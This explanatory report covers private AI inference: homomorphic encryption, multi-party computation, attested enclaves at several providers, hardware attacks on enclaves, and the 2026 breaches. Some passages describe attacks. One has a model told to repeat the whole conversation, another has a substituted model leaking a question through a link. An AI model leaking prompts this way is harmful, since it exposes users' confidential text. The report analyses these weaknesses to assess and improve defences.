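In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) gives timings for HEIR, Google's software for converting ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. A three-layer model for detecting credit card fraud takes half a millisecond on readable data and two seconds on encrypted data, a slowdown of about 4,000 times. A recommendation model slows down only about 50 times, but this understates the slowdown because the encrypted version ran on a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and the readable version ran on an ordinary processor.

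Language models are much larger. Fan and colleagues' system takes 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, about a paragraph, with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100. A system by You and colleagues uses different methods and automatically divides the work among several GPUs. It takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Its best result is 21.6 seconds, on eight of the workstation cards described earlier. These times cover only processing the prompt, not writing a full answer. Without encryption, the same step takes well under a second.

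The two papers appeared about two months apart, so progress is fast, but results in this field are hard to compare. Das and colleagues examined 62 private inference systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had been tested under conditions similar enough for a direct comparison. They also found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours of computing per token.

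To write an answer, the server must keep earlier results in encrypted form and reuse them for each new token. Lim and colleagues called this an open problem for a complete system. *Cachemir* (2026) presents an encrypted cache that does this for models up to Llama 3 8B, and by the end of November the public could try a chatbot that used this kind of cache.

### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

Belfort released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and writes about two tokens a second. Belfort says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

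Belfort says that a prompt to Bel-0 can have at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together at most 513. Its technical account gives a speed of 1.7 tokens a second, so the longest answer to a full prompt takes nearly four minutes. Bel-0 serves one request at a time. It doesn't retain earlier exchanges, so users can't ask follow-up questions. Belfort estimates that if several users shared a GPU, a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens, or about $360 for a million.

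The preview does not yet make disclosure infeasible, because all its users share one secret key and Belfort has published how to generate it. Anyone who obtains a stored prompt, including a police force with a warrant, can decrypt it, and Belfort tells people to use only test data. Some testers have used individual keys instead, but each user then has to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys. For a service with 10 million users, that comes to 450 petabytes.

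With individual keys, an order to disclose or record prompts on the server would yield only ciphertext. The server could still record the time, size and network address of each request. The user's app would handle the text before encrypting it, so an altered app could send out a copy. The user also cannot verify that the server ran the right model. If the app automatically opens links in the answer, a substituted model could write a link containing the user's question, and opening the link would send out the question in readable form.

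Matthew Green thought homomorphic encryption was workable only for models that a phone could run anyway, and Bel-0 mostly supports this view. By the formula above, a phone could generate up to 19 tokens a second with a model of the same size, about eleven times as fast as Belfort's eight data-centre GPUs. Bel-0 is still useful as a demonstration. The approach could suit a company that wants to keep its weights secret from the user while the user keeps the prompt secret from the company. Belfort plans a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027, and wants its dedicated hardware to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

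### Splitting a prompt between servers

Multi-party computation divides each number in the prompt into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. With two servers and arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, it works like this:

1. To hide the number 12, the device picks a random number, 77, and sends it to server A. It sends 35 to server B, because 77 + 35 = 112, which ends in 12. Neither server can learn anything about the 12 from its own share.
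2. To multiply the hidden number by a public weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share. Server A gets 231 and keeps 31. Server B gets 105 and keeps 5. The new shares add up to 36, as they should, and the servers have not had to communicate.
3. To multiply two hidden numbers *x* and *y*, the servers need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, all prepared in advance. They tell each other *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which look random. Each can then work out its share of the answer from *xy* = *ab* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).
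4. At the end, both servers send their shares of the result to the device, which adds them.

The exchanges in step 3 are the main communication bottleneck, according to *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026), which uses this technique to choose a model for a prompt. Non-linear functions are slow here too, because even checking whether a hidden number is above zero can take several exchanges.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaced the separate procedures for these functions with one common method. For BERT-base, a small model that analyses text, this cut the share of time spent on non-linear functions and related steps from 56 per cent in the best earlier system to 42 per cent. GPT-Neo, an older text generator, took 5.1 seconds to process 128 tokens, during which the two servers exchanged 3.9 GB of data and used up 66 GB of single-use keys prepared in advance.

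Larger models are slower still. PUMA, an earlier system with three servers, took about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Multi-party computation can be fast when researchers design the model around it. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), a small model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein takes under 10 milliseconds, but a general chatbot leaves much less room for such tailoring.

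Multi-party computation between two servers is weaker than homomorphic encryption against a surveillance demand, because an authority that can compel both companies running the servers can add up the shares and read the prompt. Putting the servers under different courts helps, as it does with a relay and a provider, but the distance slows down the exchanges between them. Most of these systems also assume that every server follows the protocol, and a company under a secret order may have to break it. In some versions the user's device replaces the second server, which leaves no second company to compel, but the device then has to take part in the whole calculation.

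Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference could make abuse harder to detect. They suggest verifying users, limiting how much each can ask, and checking outputs wherever the system deliberately reveals them. The provider of a private chatbot could not check outputs this way, because only the user sees them.

Users can adopt either kind of encrypted computation only if the provider agrees to run it, which would currently make the service much slower and more expensive. Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. Enclaves on H100 GPUs reduced a model's throughput by only 4 to 8 per cent, but they require the user to trust the hardware.

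## Running the model in attested enclaves

Enclaves are meant to prevent a server's operator from accessing its memory, and they let the provider use its best model without giving anyone the weights. Most AI services that use enclaves run the model in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a separate computer, and one server usually runs several. The hypervisor, the software that manages them, can normally read all their memory, and so can an administrator who controls it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The administrator can still switch the machine off but can't read the data in its memory.

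Memory encryption alone doesn't keep prompts from the AI provider, because the provider writes the software inside the enclave. The design study *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes the user, the model's owner and the company that runs the servers. An enclave keeps the user's text from the server company, but users who can't check what the software does with their text still have to trust the model's owner. A provider under a secret order could put a logging program in a working enclave. An enclave therefore offers little protection against surveillance demands without attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.

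### From starting the server to erasing the question

*Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper Meta last updated in October 2026, describes what happens to a question when someone asks Meta's protected chatbot about, for example, a medical symptom. Other services differ in the details.

1. Before any question arrives, the server measures its own software as it starts. AMD's security processor, a small separate part of the main chip, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Each layer then checks the hash of the next one before running it. A single added line of logging code would change the result, so the provider can't swap in different software and get the same measurement. A hash only identifies software, however. If the original version contains a bug or a hidden log, the measurement will match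 perfectly.
2. The user's app connects and sends a random number that it has just generated. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory. The security processor then signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and the public key. It signs with a key unique to that chip, which AMD's certificates vouch for. An ordinary server can't produce such a report, so it can't pose as an enclave. The user has to trust AMD to build the chip correctly and to guard its root keys.
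3. The app checks the report. It has AMD's root key built in, along with the oldest firmware versions it will accept and the key of Cloudflare, which keeps the transparency log. It confirms the chip's signature and its own random number, then checks that Cloudflare has signed an entry for each piece of software. If anything is missing, it doesn't connect. This stops Meta from running unlisted software in secret, provided that Cloudflare signs no secret entries and the app really makes the check. Meta writes the app.
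4. The app encrypts the question with keys that only it and the enclave hold. The machines at the edge of Meta's network, which on an ordinary service would undo the encryption, pass on ciphertext. A third-party relay hides the user's network address while Meta picks a server.
5. The model runs on a GPU, which is a separate chip, so the text has to leave the processor. The enclave first checks a signed report from the GPU against reference values from Nvidia, then opens an encrypted channel to it. The GPU also locks its debugging ports and performance counters. The server's own operating system therefore can't copy the text on its way between the chips. The user now has to trust Nvidia as well, and anyone who can touch the machine, because the H100 GPU does not encrypt its memory or its links to other GPUs. Meta considers these hard to tap because they are so fast.
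6. The enclave encrypts the answer for the user's device and discards the question, along with the intermediate numbers that the model computed from it. It has no database, so the app has to send the whole conversation again with each new message. An investigator who arrives the next day will find no text on the server. No chip enforces this last step. It depends on the software from step 1 deleting what it should, which is why outsiders need to be able to examine that software.

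The random number in step 2 is easy to leave out, and Meta's engineers originally did. Without it, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, then shown them to users from a fake server indefinitely. Meta added the number before launch.

Log entries also expire, after weeks for the operating system image and months for the models. If they didn't, Meta or an attacker inside its network could go back to an old version with a known vulnerability and still pass the check. The enclave gets the date from an authenticated time service because the hypervisor could supply a false one.

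### Apple's five requirements

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple devices. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips, which have the same security hardware as an iPhone. Apple set five requirements for the system.

- Stateless computation: a server may use a request only to answer it, and must keep nothing afterwards. Each server also picks new random disk keys whenever it restarts, so anything that it wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable.
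- Enforceable guarantees: privacy can't depend on a component that Apple has no technical means of constraining. Load balancers, for instance, never receive the keys to a request. The servers run only code from a signed list that nobody can extend while the machine is on.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no remote login or debugging tools for these servers, even during an outage. The system has no general-purpose logging either, and only log entries of a predefined form can leave a server.
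- Non-targetability: nobody can steer one chosen user's requests to a compromised machine. Each device encrypts its request for a small group of servers, and the load balancer proposes the group without knowing who is asking.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can get the software and confirm that the live servers are running it.

The third requirement bears most directly on compelled capture. At an ordinary provider, an engineer under a legal order could log in to a server and start copying prompts the same day. Apple's engineers would have no way to log in, so they would need to write and sign a new version of the software, which would then appear in the public log.

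Apple also takes physical attacks more seriously than most. It makes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. Several teams inspect the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after these inspections. They make it harder to tamper with a server in transit, but would do less against a team that had months alone with a machine already in service. Apple relies on non-targetability to limit what such a team could learn about any particular person.

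In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's version of confidential virtual machines. The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple no longer made the chips or owned the buildings, so it added two main protections. It keeps every Google machine in the system on an append-only ledger that can be checked cryptographically, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. If someone stole Intel's signing keys, or a court forced Intel to vouch for a false measurement, the component would still need a valid attestation from another vendor.

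Apple also publishes the host software that runs outside the enclave, because a hypervisor can sometimes infer secrets from timing and other side effects without reading memory. Many confidential computing systems treat the host software as hostile and leave it out of the attestation.

This is probably the strongest arrangement any company has described for rented servers, but it has limits. Apple, Google, Nvidia and Intel are all American companies, so the same government could issue orders to both vendors. Apple also said it would phase in the protections over the summer preview, so early requests did not have all of them. Apple alone approves the software, so an order to change it would still go to Apple, whoever owns the data centre.

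### What a transparency log reveals

A log entry usually contains only a hash, which shows that a new version exists and that every user's device will accept the same one. Researchers need the program itself to find out what the version does, and they may have to wait for it. Apple promises to publish software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Meta withholds some security fixes until its suppliers have announced them, typically for up to 90 days. A provider ordered to collect prompts could therefore, at worst, do so for about three months before outsiders could examine the code, although they would see the new log entry at once.

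Logs also differ in how hard they are to falsify. Many use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single number. Anyone who saved last month's number can detect whether the operator has since changed or removed an older entry. Apple describes its log as cryptographically tamper-proof in this way. Cloudflare keeps Meta's log as a simple list without a Merkle tree, so outsiders have to rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

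Some logged items stay secret permanently. Meta lets eligible researchers examine its programs, but not its models or its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The log would show that Meta had changed a system prompt, but not the new wording. Although a prompt is not code, changing it could still affect privacy. Meta's enclaves now support web searches, so a reworded prompt might lead the model to put more of the user's question into a search query, which leaves the enclave. The safeguards around those queries would have to catch the added information.

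### How the other services compare

Meta first used its enclaves to summarise unread WhatsApp messages. Incognito Chat, which it announced on 13 May 2026 according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), uses the same system for a general chatbot. Outsiders have examined the system more closely than most. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, before message summaries launched. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all minor. NCC Group (2025), another security firm, also audited the summaries, but did not examine the companies that users have to trust instead of Meta: Fastly (which runs the relay), Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary, calls the product a new bar for confidential AI but notes that Meta has given researchers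 only part of the access it promised.

Google announced its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. These are not enclaves in the usual sense, but Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes them as a hardened platform with comparable properties. The user's device makes an encrypted connection to a front-end server in an AMD enclave, which passes the request to the other servers.

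The weak point is that Google checks its own servers. An internal service compares their attestations with its own reference values and issues a secret key to the ones that pass. Users' devices accept a server that can prove it has the key. This protects users well against a rogue employee or a hacked machine, but less well against an order to Google, because Google runs the service that issues the keys. The company planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Until they can, Google's design relies more than Apple's on a promise backed by audits.

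OpenAI's Private Inference is much newer. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. OpenAI says that prompts and answers stay encrypted while "attested confidential environments" process them, and that outsiders can verify this. It is still building up the necessary hardware and has not set a general release date. An auditor would want to know which chips OpenAI uses, who keeps the log and whether customers' own software checks the attestation.

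Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's chatbot, has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its software. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (2026) explains that anyone can build Confer's published proxy and server image and get bit-for-bit identical files. They can then compare these with the live server's attestation. Each release is also in a transparency log. Confer relies on openly published models, so users give up some quality. At launch, people without a subscription could send only 20 messages a day, and Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service* put the unlimited plan at $35 a month.

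In November 2025, the browser company Brave began testing enclaves, rented from NEAR AI, for its assistant Leo in an early test version of its browser. At first Brave checked the attestations itself and showed users a label, so users had to trust Brave's check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, retests the attestations of NEAR AI and other providers daily. It gives NEAR AI a passing "Stage 1" verdict, partly because the company records every software change on a public blockchain. That verdict applies only to apps that encrypt messages all the way to the enclave, so it doesn't automatically extend to Leo.

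The study by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how to build such a service. The design depends on whether the GPU supports enclaves. If it does, the text can reach the GPU still encrypted, with the processor only passing it along, or it can go through a second enclave on the processor. If it doesn't, engineers have to attach the GPU to the processor's enclave, which then has to protect a device that wasn't designed for this. The study also treats keeping the model secret as a separate goal. An enclave can keep the weights from the server company and, for the most dangerous models, even from the developer's own staff. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to build enclaves, whatever they think of surveillance.

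The entries for Google, Confer and Leo describe those services as they were at launch.

| System | Published software | Public log | Independent audit | Relay | Physical attacks | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | All programs, some source code | Yes | Researchers can test it for rewards | Third party | In scope | Let staff log in to a live server |
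| Meta Private Processing and Incognito Chat | Programs, for eligible researchers | Yes, at Cloudflare | Trail of Bits, NCC Group | Fastly | In scope, partly covered | Bring back old Incognito chats |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes only | Yes | NCC Group | Third parties | In scope, partly through guarded buildings | Show outsiders its attestation evidence |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Serve the general public |
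| Confer | Proxy and server image | Yes | None known | None described | Not stated | Run on Linux without an add-on |
| Brave Leo with NEAR AI | Not stated for Leo | NEAR AI's changes, on a blockchain | Daily automated checks of NEAR AI | Brave's own server | Not stated | Let users check attestation themselves |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic study | Recommends letting users audit the software | Not covered | Recommended for the most sensitive models | Not covered | Protection needed for the most sensitive models | Serve anyone, as it is only a design |

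Incognito Chat illustrates what users give up. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* points out that nobody can reopen an old conversation, because Meta's servers hold no copy. At launch it also handled only text, according to Build Fast with AI, because the software for images did not yet work in the enclaves. The first limit follows from Meta's choice not to store anything, and a provider could avoid it by saving the history encrypted with the user's key. The second is an engineering limit that other providers may not share.

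### Slowdowns and costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in both kinds of enclave. On ordinary processors, throughput fell by less than 10 per cent and delays grew by up to 20 per cent. On H100 GPUs, throughput fell by 4 to 8 per cent, and the loss shrank as inputs got longer and the GPU handled more requests at once.

The likely reason is that the H100 computes on unencrypted data at full speed, and most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that passes between it and the CPU. A bigger model does more computation for each byte that crosses this link. Hazy Research measured a very small delay with long inputs, which fits this explanation.

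Attestation adds overhead beyond the slowdown from the hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system similar to Apple's, built on Intel TDX and an H100, and measures the overhead of the system's checks and encryption separately. When the system served Llama 3 8B, these added a single-digit percentage to the time the GPU spent on each request.

For a provider with 1,000 GPUs, a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput means buying or renting another 42 to 87 to serve the same users. At an assumed $3 an hour per GPU, the extra GPUs would cost between $1.1 million and $2.3 million a year, which is significant but hardly prohibitive on top of $26 million for the original thousand. CPUs are cheaper to rent than GPUs, and Chrapek and colleagues found that CPU enclaves could be more economical for some workloads.

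Going without a cache may cost more than the encryption. An ordinary chatbot can save the intermediate numbers from earlier messages and reuse them, but Meta's enclaves discard them after every request. If each exchange in a conversation adds 300 tokens, a service with a cache processes about 3,000 tokens over ten exchanges. A service without one reprocesses the whole conversation each time, for a total of 16,500. Long conversations therefore become noticeably more expensive, though the bill grows less than fivefold because reading old tokens is much cheaper than writing new ones.

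Enclaves also make faults slower to fix. Meta's staff can't log in to a live enclave, and text logs leave it only if they match patterns approved in advance. The patterns are part of the measured software, so even a slightly more detailed error message requires a new release and a new entry in the log of releases. As a result, nobody can quietly widen the logging for an investigator.

OpenAI has not published a price for Private Inference, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The measured slowdowns are small, so OpenAI has little reason to charge much more than it does for ordinary use, unless suitable hardware stays scarce.

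### Which demands the design defeats

If an enclave stores nothing, a warrant for past conversations would produce no text, as long as the software stays unchanged and the hardware remains secure. The provider could still hand over account details, payment records and any connection records it keeps. In Meta's system, some requests go directly to the enclave after the relay has helped choose a server, and these can reveal the user's network address to Meta. Police could also search the phone for anything the app saves there.

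The same design also protects the text of messages from compelled capture, whereas deleting logs on an ordinary server does not. The provider can record every message that reaches its network, but it gets only the ciphertext and the size and time of each message. To read the text, it would have to change the software or break the hardware's security.

The provider can still be compelled to modify the system, but it can't keep the change secret as long as users' devices check the log themselves and someone is reading it.

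Enclaves do nothing against compelled service, and they also prevent the provider from reading what an agency asks the model.

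## How enclave protections fail and how to detect it

An enclave can fail even when its attestation is valid. Attestation is evidence that a genuine chip has loaded certain software, but that software may have bugs, and someone may have tampered with the machine around it. The table sorts these failures by cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Does attestation still pass? | What an outsider might notice |
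|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Someone with access to the server extracts secret keys | Yes | One chip's identity turning up in the wrong place |
| Unmeasured input | The operator feeds the enclave a setting or file that the hash does not cover | Yes | An input missing from the list of measured items |
| Bug in approved software | An intruder gets in through a program that everyone has accepted | Yes | The bug, if the code is public |
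| Protection left off | Users' text goes to a server in a test mode or outside the enclave | Not if the app checks the server it actually uses | A missing or unexpected attestation |
| Weak message format | A machine along the way swaps a key or adds text | Yes | Fields that travel outside the encryption |
| False signature | The chip maker vouches for a chip that does not exist | Yes | A chip that appears on no published list |

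### Physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so that everything the processor stores there passes through it. The processor encrypts the data first, but current server processors turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes deduce a secret key from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of the attacks.

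WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap recovered attestation keys from SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, only by recording memory traffic. Battering RAM tampered with the traffic, using a board that behaves normally while the server starts up, passes every check, and then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), the board cost $50 and the attack also affected SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

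TEE.fail matters more for AI services because it works on DDR5 memory and on the confidential virtual machines that those services use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the key used to certify attestations from an Intel server with all its security updates. They could then sign a report claiming that any software they chose was running in an enclave, when there was no enclave. They also passed off an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. Using both techniques, they ran an unprotected language-model interface that passed every check. The interface used dstack, the open-source software on which the AI hosting companies Phala and NEAR AI build their services.

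The chip makers replied that they were not responsible for fixing these attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption is not designed to protect against attacks with an interposer, although an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives some protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position for the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation.

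Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption on existing processors with a software update. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the ciphertext with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted servers to protect up to a terabyte. After WireTap, Phala announced that it would leave SGX for Intel's newer TDX and Nvidia's protected GPUs, but the TEE.fail attack then bypassed the protections of both.

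### Why an order would fall on the operator

These attacks require someone to open the server and control its operating system. A thief would find that difficult, but the company that runs the data centre already has both kinds of access, and the cameras and locked cages that keep out burglars belong to it. Chip makers expect that company to guard the machines, while users of a private chatbot want an enclave so that they don't have to trust the company. Chuang and colleagues point out this mismatch, which is the main weakness of enclaves against surveillance demands.

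An authority that wanted to break an enclave would therefore go to the operator, which can take a server out of service and let specialists work on it for weeks. An AI provider that rents its servers might never find out. The operator could not easily argue in court that the cost made compliance infeasible, since the equipment costs less than a laptop. The expertise would cost far more, but a government could supply that itself.

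Some services now ask for proof of where a server is. Phala has worked with Intel, NEAR AI and others on a standard called Proof-of-Cloud, which ties an enclave to a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme in which an organisation vouches for its own machines. Cloud companies may not provide such proof themselves. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation for TDX and SEV-SNP contained no real endorsement from Google.

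Proof of location helps against a hobbyist who runs a rogue server at home, but much less against an order to the operator, because the proof would correctly show that the server is in the operator's building.

A public list of approved chips helps a little more against stolen attestation keys. Each key belongs to one chip, so the reports it signs should be traceable to that chip. If users' apps accept only listed chips, an operator with a stolen key has to use a listed chip's identity, and an auditor might notice that identity being used in two places or for more traffic than one machine could handle. Trail of Bits found that Meta needed tighter control over which processors WhatsApp's system would trust, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised servers in an external log.

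### Inputs that the hash does not cover

Several of the 28 problems that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system arose because the enclave acted on information that its attestation did not cover. Meta's servers could therefore have misbehaved and still passed attestation.

Meta's system loaded configuration files after the chip had measured the software, so the measurement did not cover them. A dishonest employee could have added a setting that made the enclave load an extra program, which could have copied every message to another server. Meta now limits the characters that a setting may contain and rejects dangerous settings.

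Another flaw involved the list of devices that an operating system reads as it starts. The hypervisor supplies this list, but the measurement left it out, so a false list could have included an imaginary device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Meta's start-up program now checks the list's signature, and any tampering changes the measurement.

The app also checked whether AMD's firmware was recent, but it relied on the version the firmware reported. An attacker with an old, vulnerable version could have reported a newer one. The app now reads the version from a certificate that AMD has signed.

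If Meta had launched without fixing the settings problem, an engineer under a secret order could have started recording messages without publishing new software, and the transparency log would have shown nothing unusual. Outsiders can find such a gap only by studying how the enclave starts up and checking whether the hash covers everything it reads. Trail of Bits thinks many of the problems would have been found sooner if Meta had tested what happens when components behave incorrectly.

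New flaws keep turning up in systems that experts have already examined. In July 2026 Antipov (2026), in *Защищенные чаты WhatsApp и скрытая подмена серверов*, reported a critical flaw in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The flaw meant that a secure channel could lead to the wrong server. In August Apple paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. According to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, it let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect the system's telemetry, the technical data that servers report about themselves. The payment is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Apple's rewards get people to look for flaws.

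### The incidents of November 2026

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used one of these canaries, Dragos knew which prompt they had read. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October.

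OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such companies, dropped three of them. It also withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's connection for one model), some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had not named the three companies by 1 December (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). They were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026).

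Canary keys work well for catching thieves, who use the keys they steal, but are less good at detecting surveillance. An agency that only wanted to read the prompts would have no reason to try the keys, so an unused canary key is weak evidence that nobody is reading the prompts.

Phala's breach was surprising because the company runs models only in enclaves. Miller writes that an enclave should have stopped this attack, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The intruder also had to get in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave did not protect. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after 11 November.

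On 31 May, in Phala's second serious incident of the year, an attacker began changing customers' confidential virtual machines by adding a malicious script that ran before they started. According to Phala, the attack lasted about a day, and a customer reported it before the company's own monitoring detected it.

At NEAR AI the enclave was switched on, but the fault was in the software inside it, which included SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang has a route for updating a model's weights that can also be used to run new code, so its developers intended it to be protected by a password. NEAR AI had never set one. Its proxy should still have blocked outside requests, but the proxy also had a bug, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used both flaws to reach the route.

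NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as one server processed them. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and the chat history of 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored private chats.

Checking NEAR AI's attestation would not have revealed the attack, because the server had started with exactly the software the company had published. Reading the code could have revealed it, and the app maker teemoon, which reviews every NEAR AI release, came close. In August it pointed out that the control routes needed no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. But it missed both the bug in the proxy and the route that could run code.

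Mistakes like these matter for compelled surveillance because a provider under a secret order to give access could leave a control route open on purpose, let the agency in, and call it an oversight if anyone noticed. Nothing suggests that NEAR AI did this. But an outsider could not easily tell a deliberate opening from an accidental one, so an auditor should treat any open route as a failure, whatever the explanation.

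### Why the reviews missed Venice's flaw

Venice resells private AI services, including models hosted by Phala. Its app encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it, and the enclave encrypts the answer with a key that it receives along with the prompt. In late November a researcher known as KTibow reported that this key is sent outside the encrypted part of the message. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part on every request, so an employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute a different key and read the answers.

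The prompts were at risk too. KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could read a conversation by adding an instruction telling the model to repeat everything so far. A government could order Venice to do this to a single customer. Venice would not have to alter the enclave or publish anything, and every attestation would still pass.

Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed the flaw. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built a tool for encrypting requests to Venice. Miller attributes such failures to ad hoc auditing. Reviewers usually look for places where the company running the server could change the software without the attestation showing it. That search would probably miss Venice's flaw, because the enclave software was working as its designers intended and the weakness was in the message format.

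Hardly anyone is paid to look for flaws in these systems. According to Miller, dstack, the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted mode, has had only one professional audit. Two consultants from zkSecurity examined parts of it for about three weeks in 2025. Miller knows of no bug bounty programme that covers any of these companies' private services.

### Objections to enclaves and the defenders' reply

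The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, doubts that enclaves belong in private messaging at all. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that run on a company's server, where users have to rely on an enclave. An enclave doesn't offer the mathematical guarantee that end-to-end encryption helps to give.

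Daniel Kahn Gillmor made a sharper objection in an article about Meta's system for WhatsApp, written for the ACLU, the American civil liberties group. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a summary he wrote as dkg, he says that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. He thinks anyone who wants AI in their chats should run it on their own device.

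The physical attacks of 2025 support Gillmor on this point. The most important adversary is the operator, who can open the server, and chip makers explicitly decline to protect against anyone who can do that. A company that says "not even we can read your messages" is therefore claiming more than the chip makers do.

Defenders mostly accept that the technology has faults but argue that enclaves still make surveillance harder and leave evidence of it. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws it found in WhatsApp's system to the implementation rather than the idea, and concludes, with qualifications, that enclaves can work. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that a long list of known bugs does not show that an approach is fundamentally broken, since all complex systems have bugs. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* argues that legal protection for conversations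 with AI needs a credible minimum of technical protection, because a provider's promise isn't enough.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare enclaves with. For messages between friends, the alternative is end-to-end encryption with no AI on a server, and adding an enclave makes those messages less safe. For questions to a hosted chatbot, the alternative is usually an ordinary server, where the operator can record everything unnoticed. With an enclave, the operator would have to break into hardware, publish altered software or exploit a mistake in code that others may be reading to record them. Gillmor is right about the first case. His advice to run the model locally is also the safest option in the second, but only for people who can manage with a smaller model.

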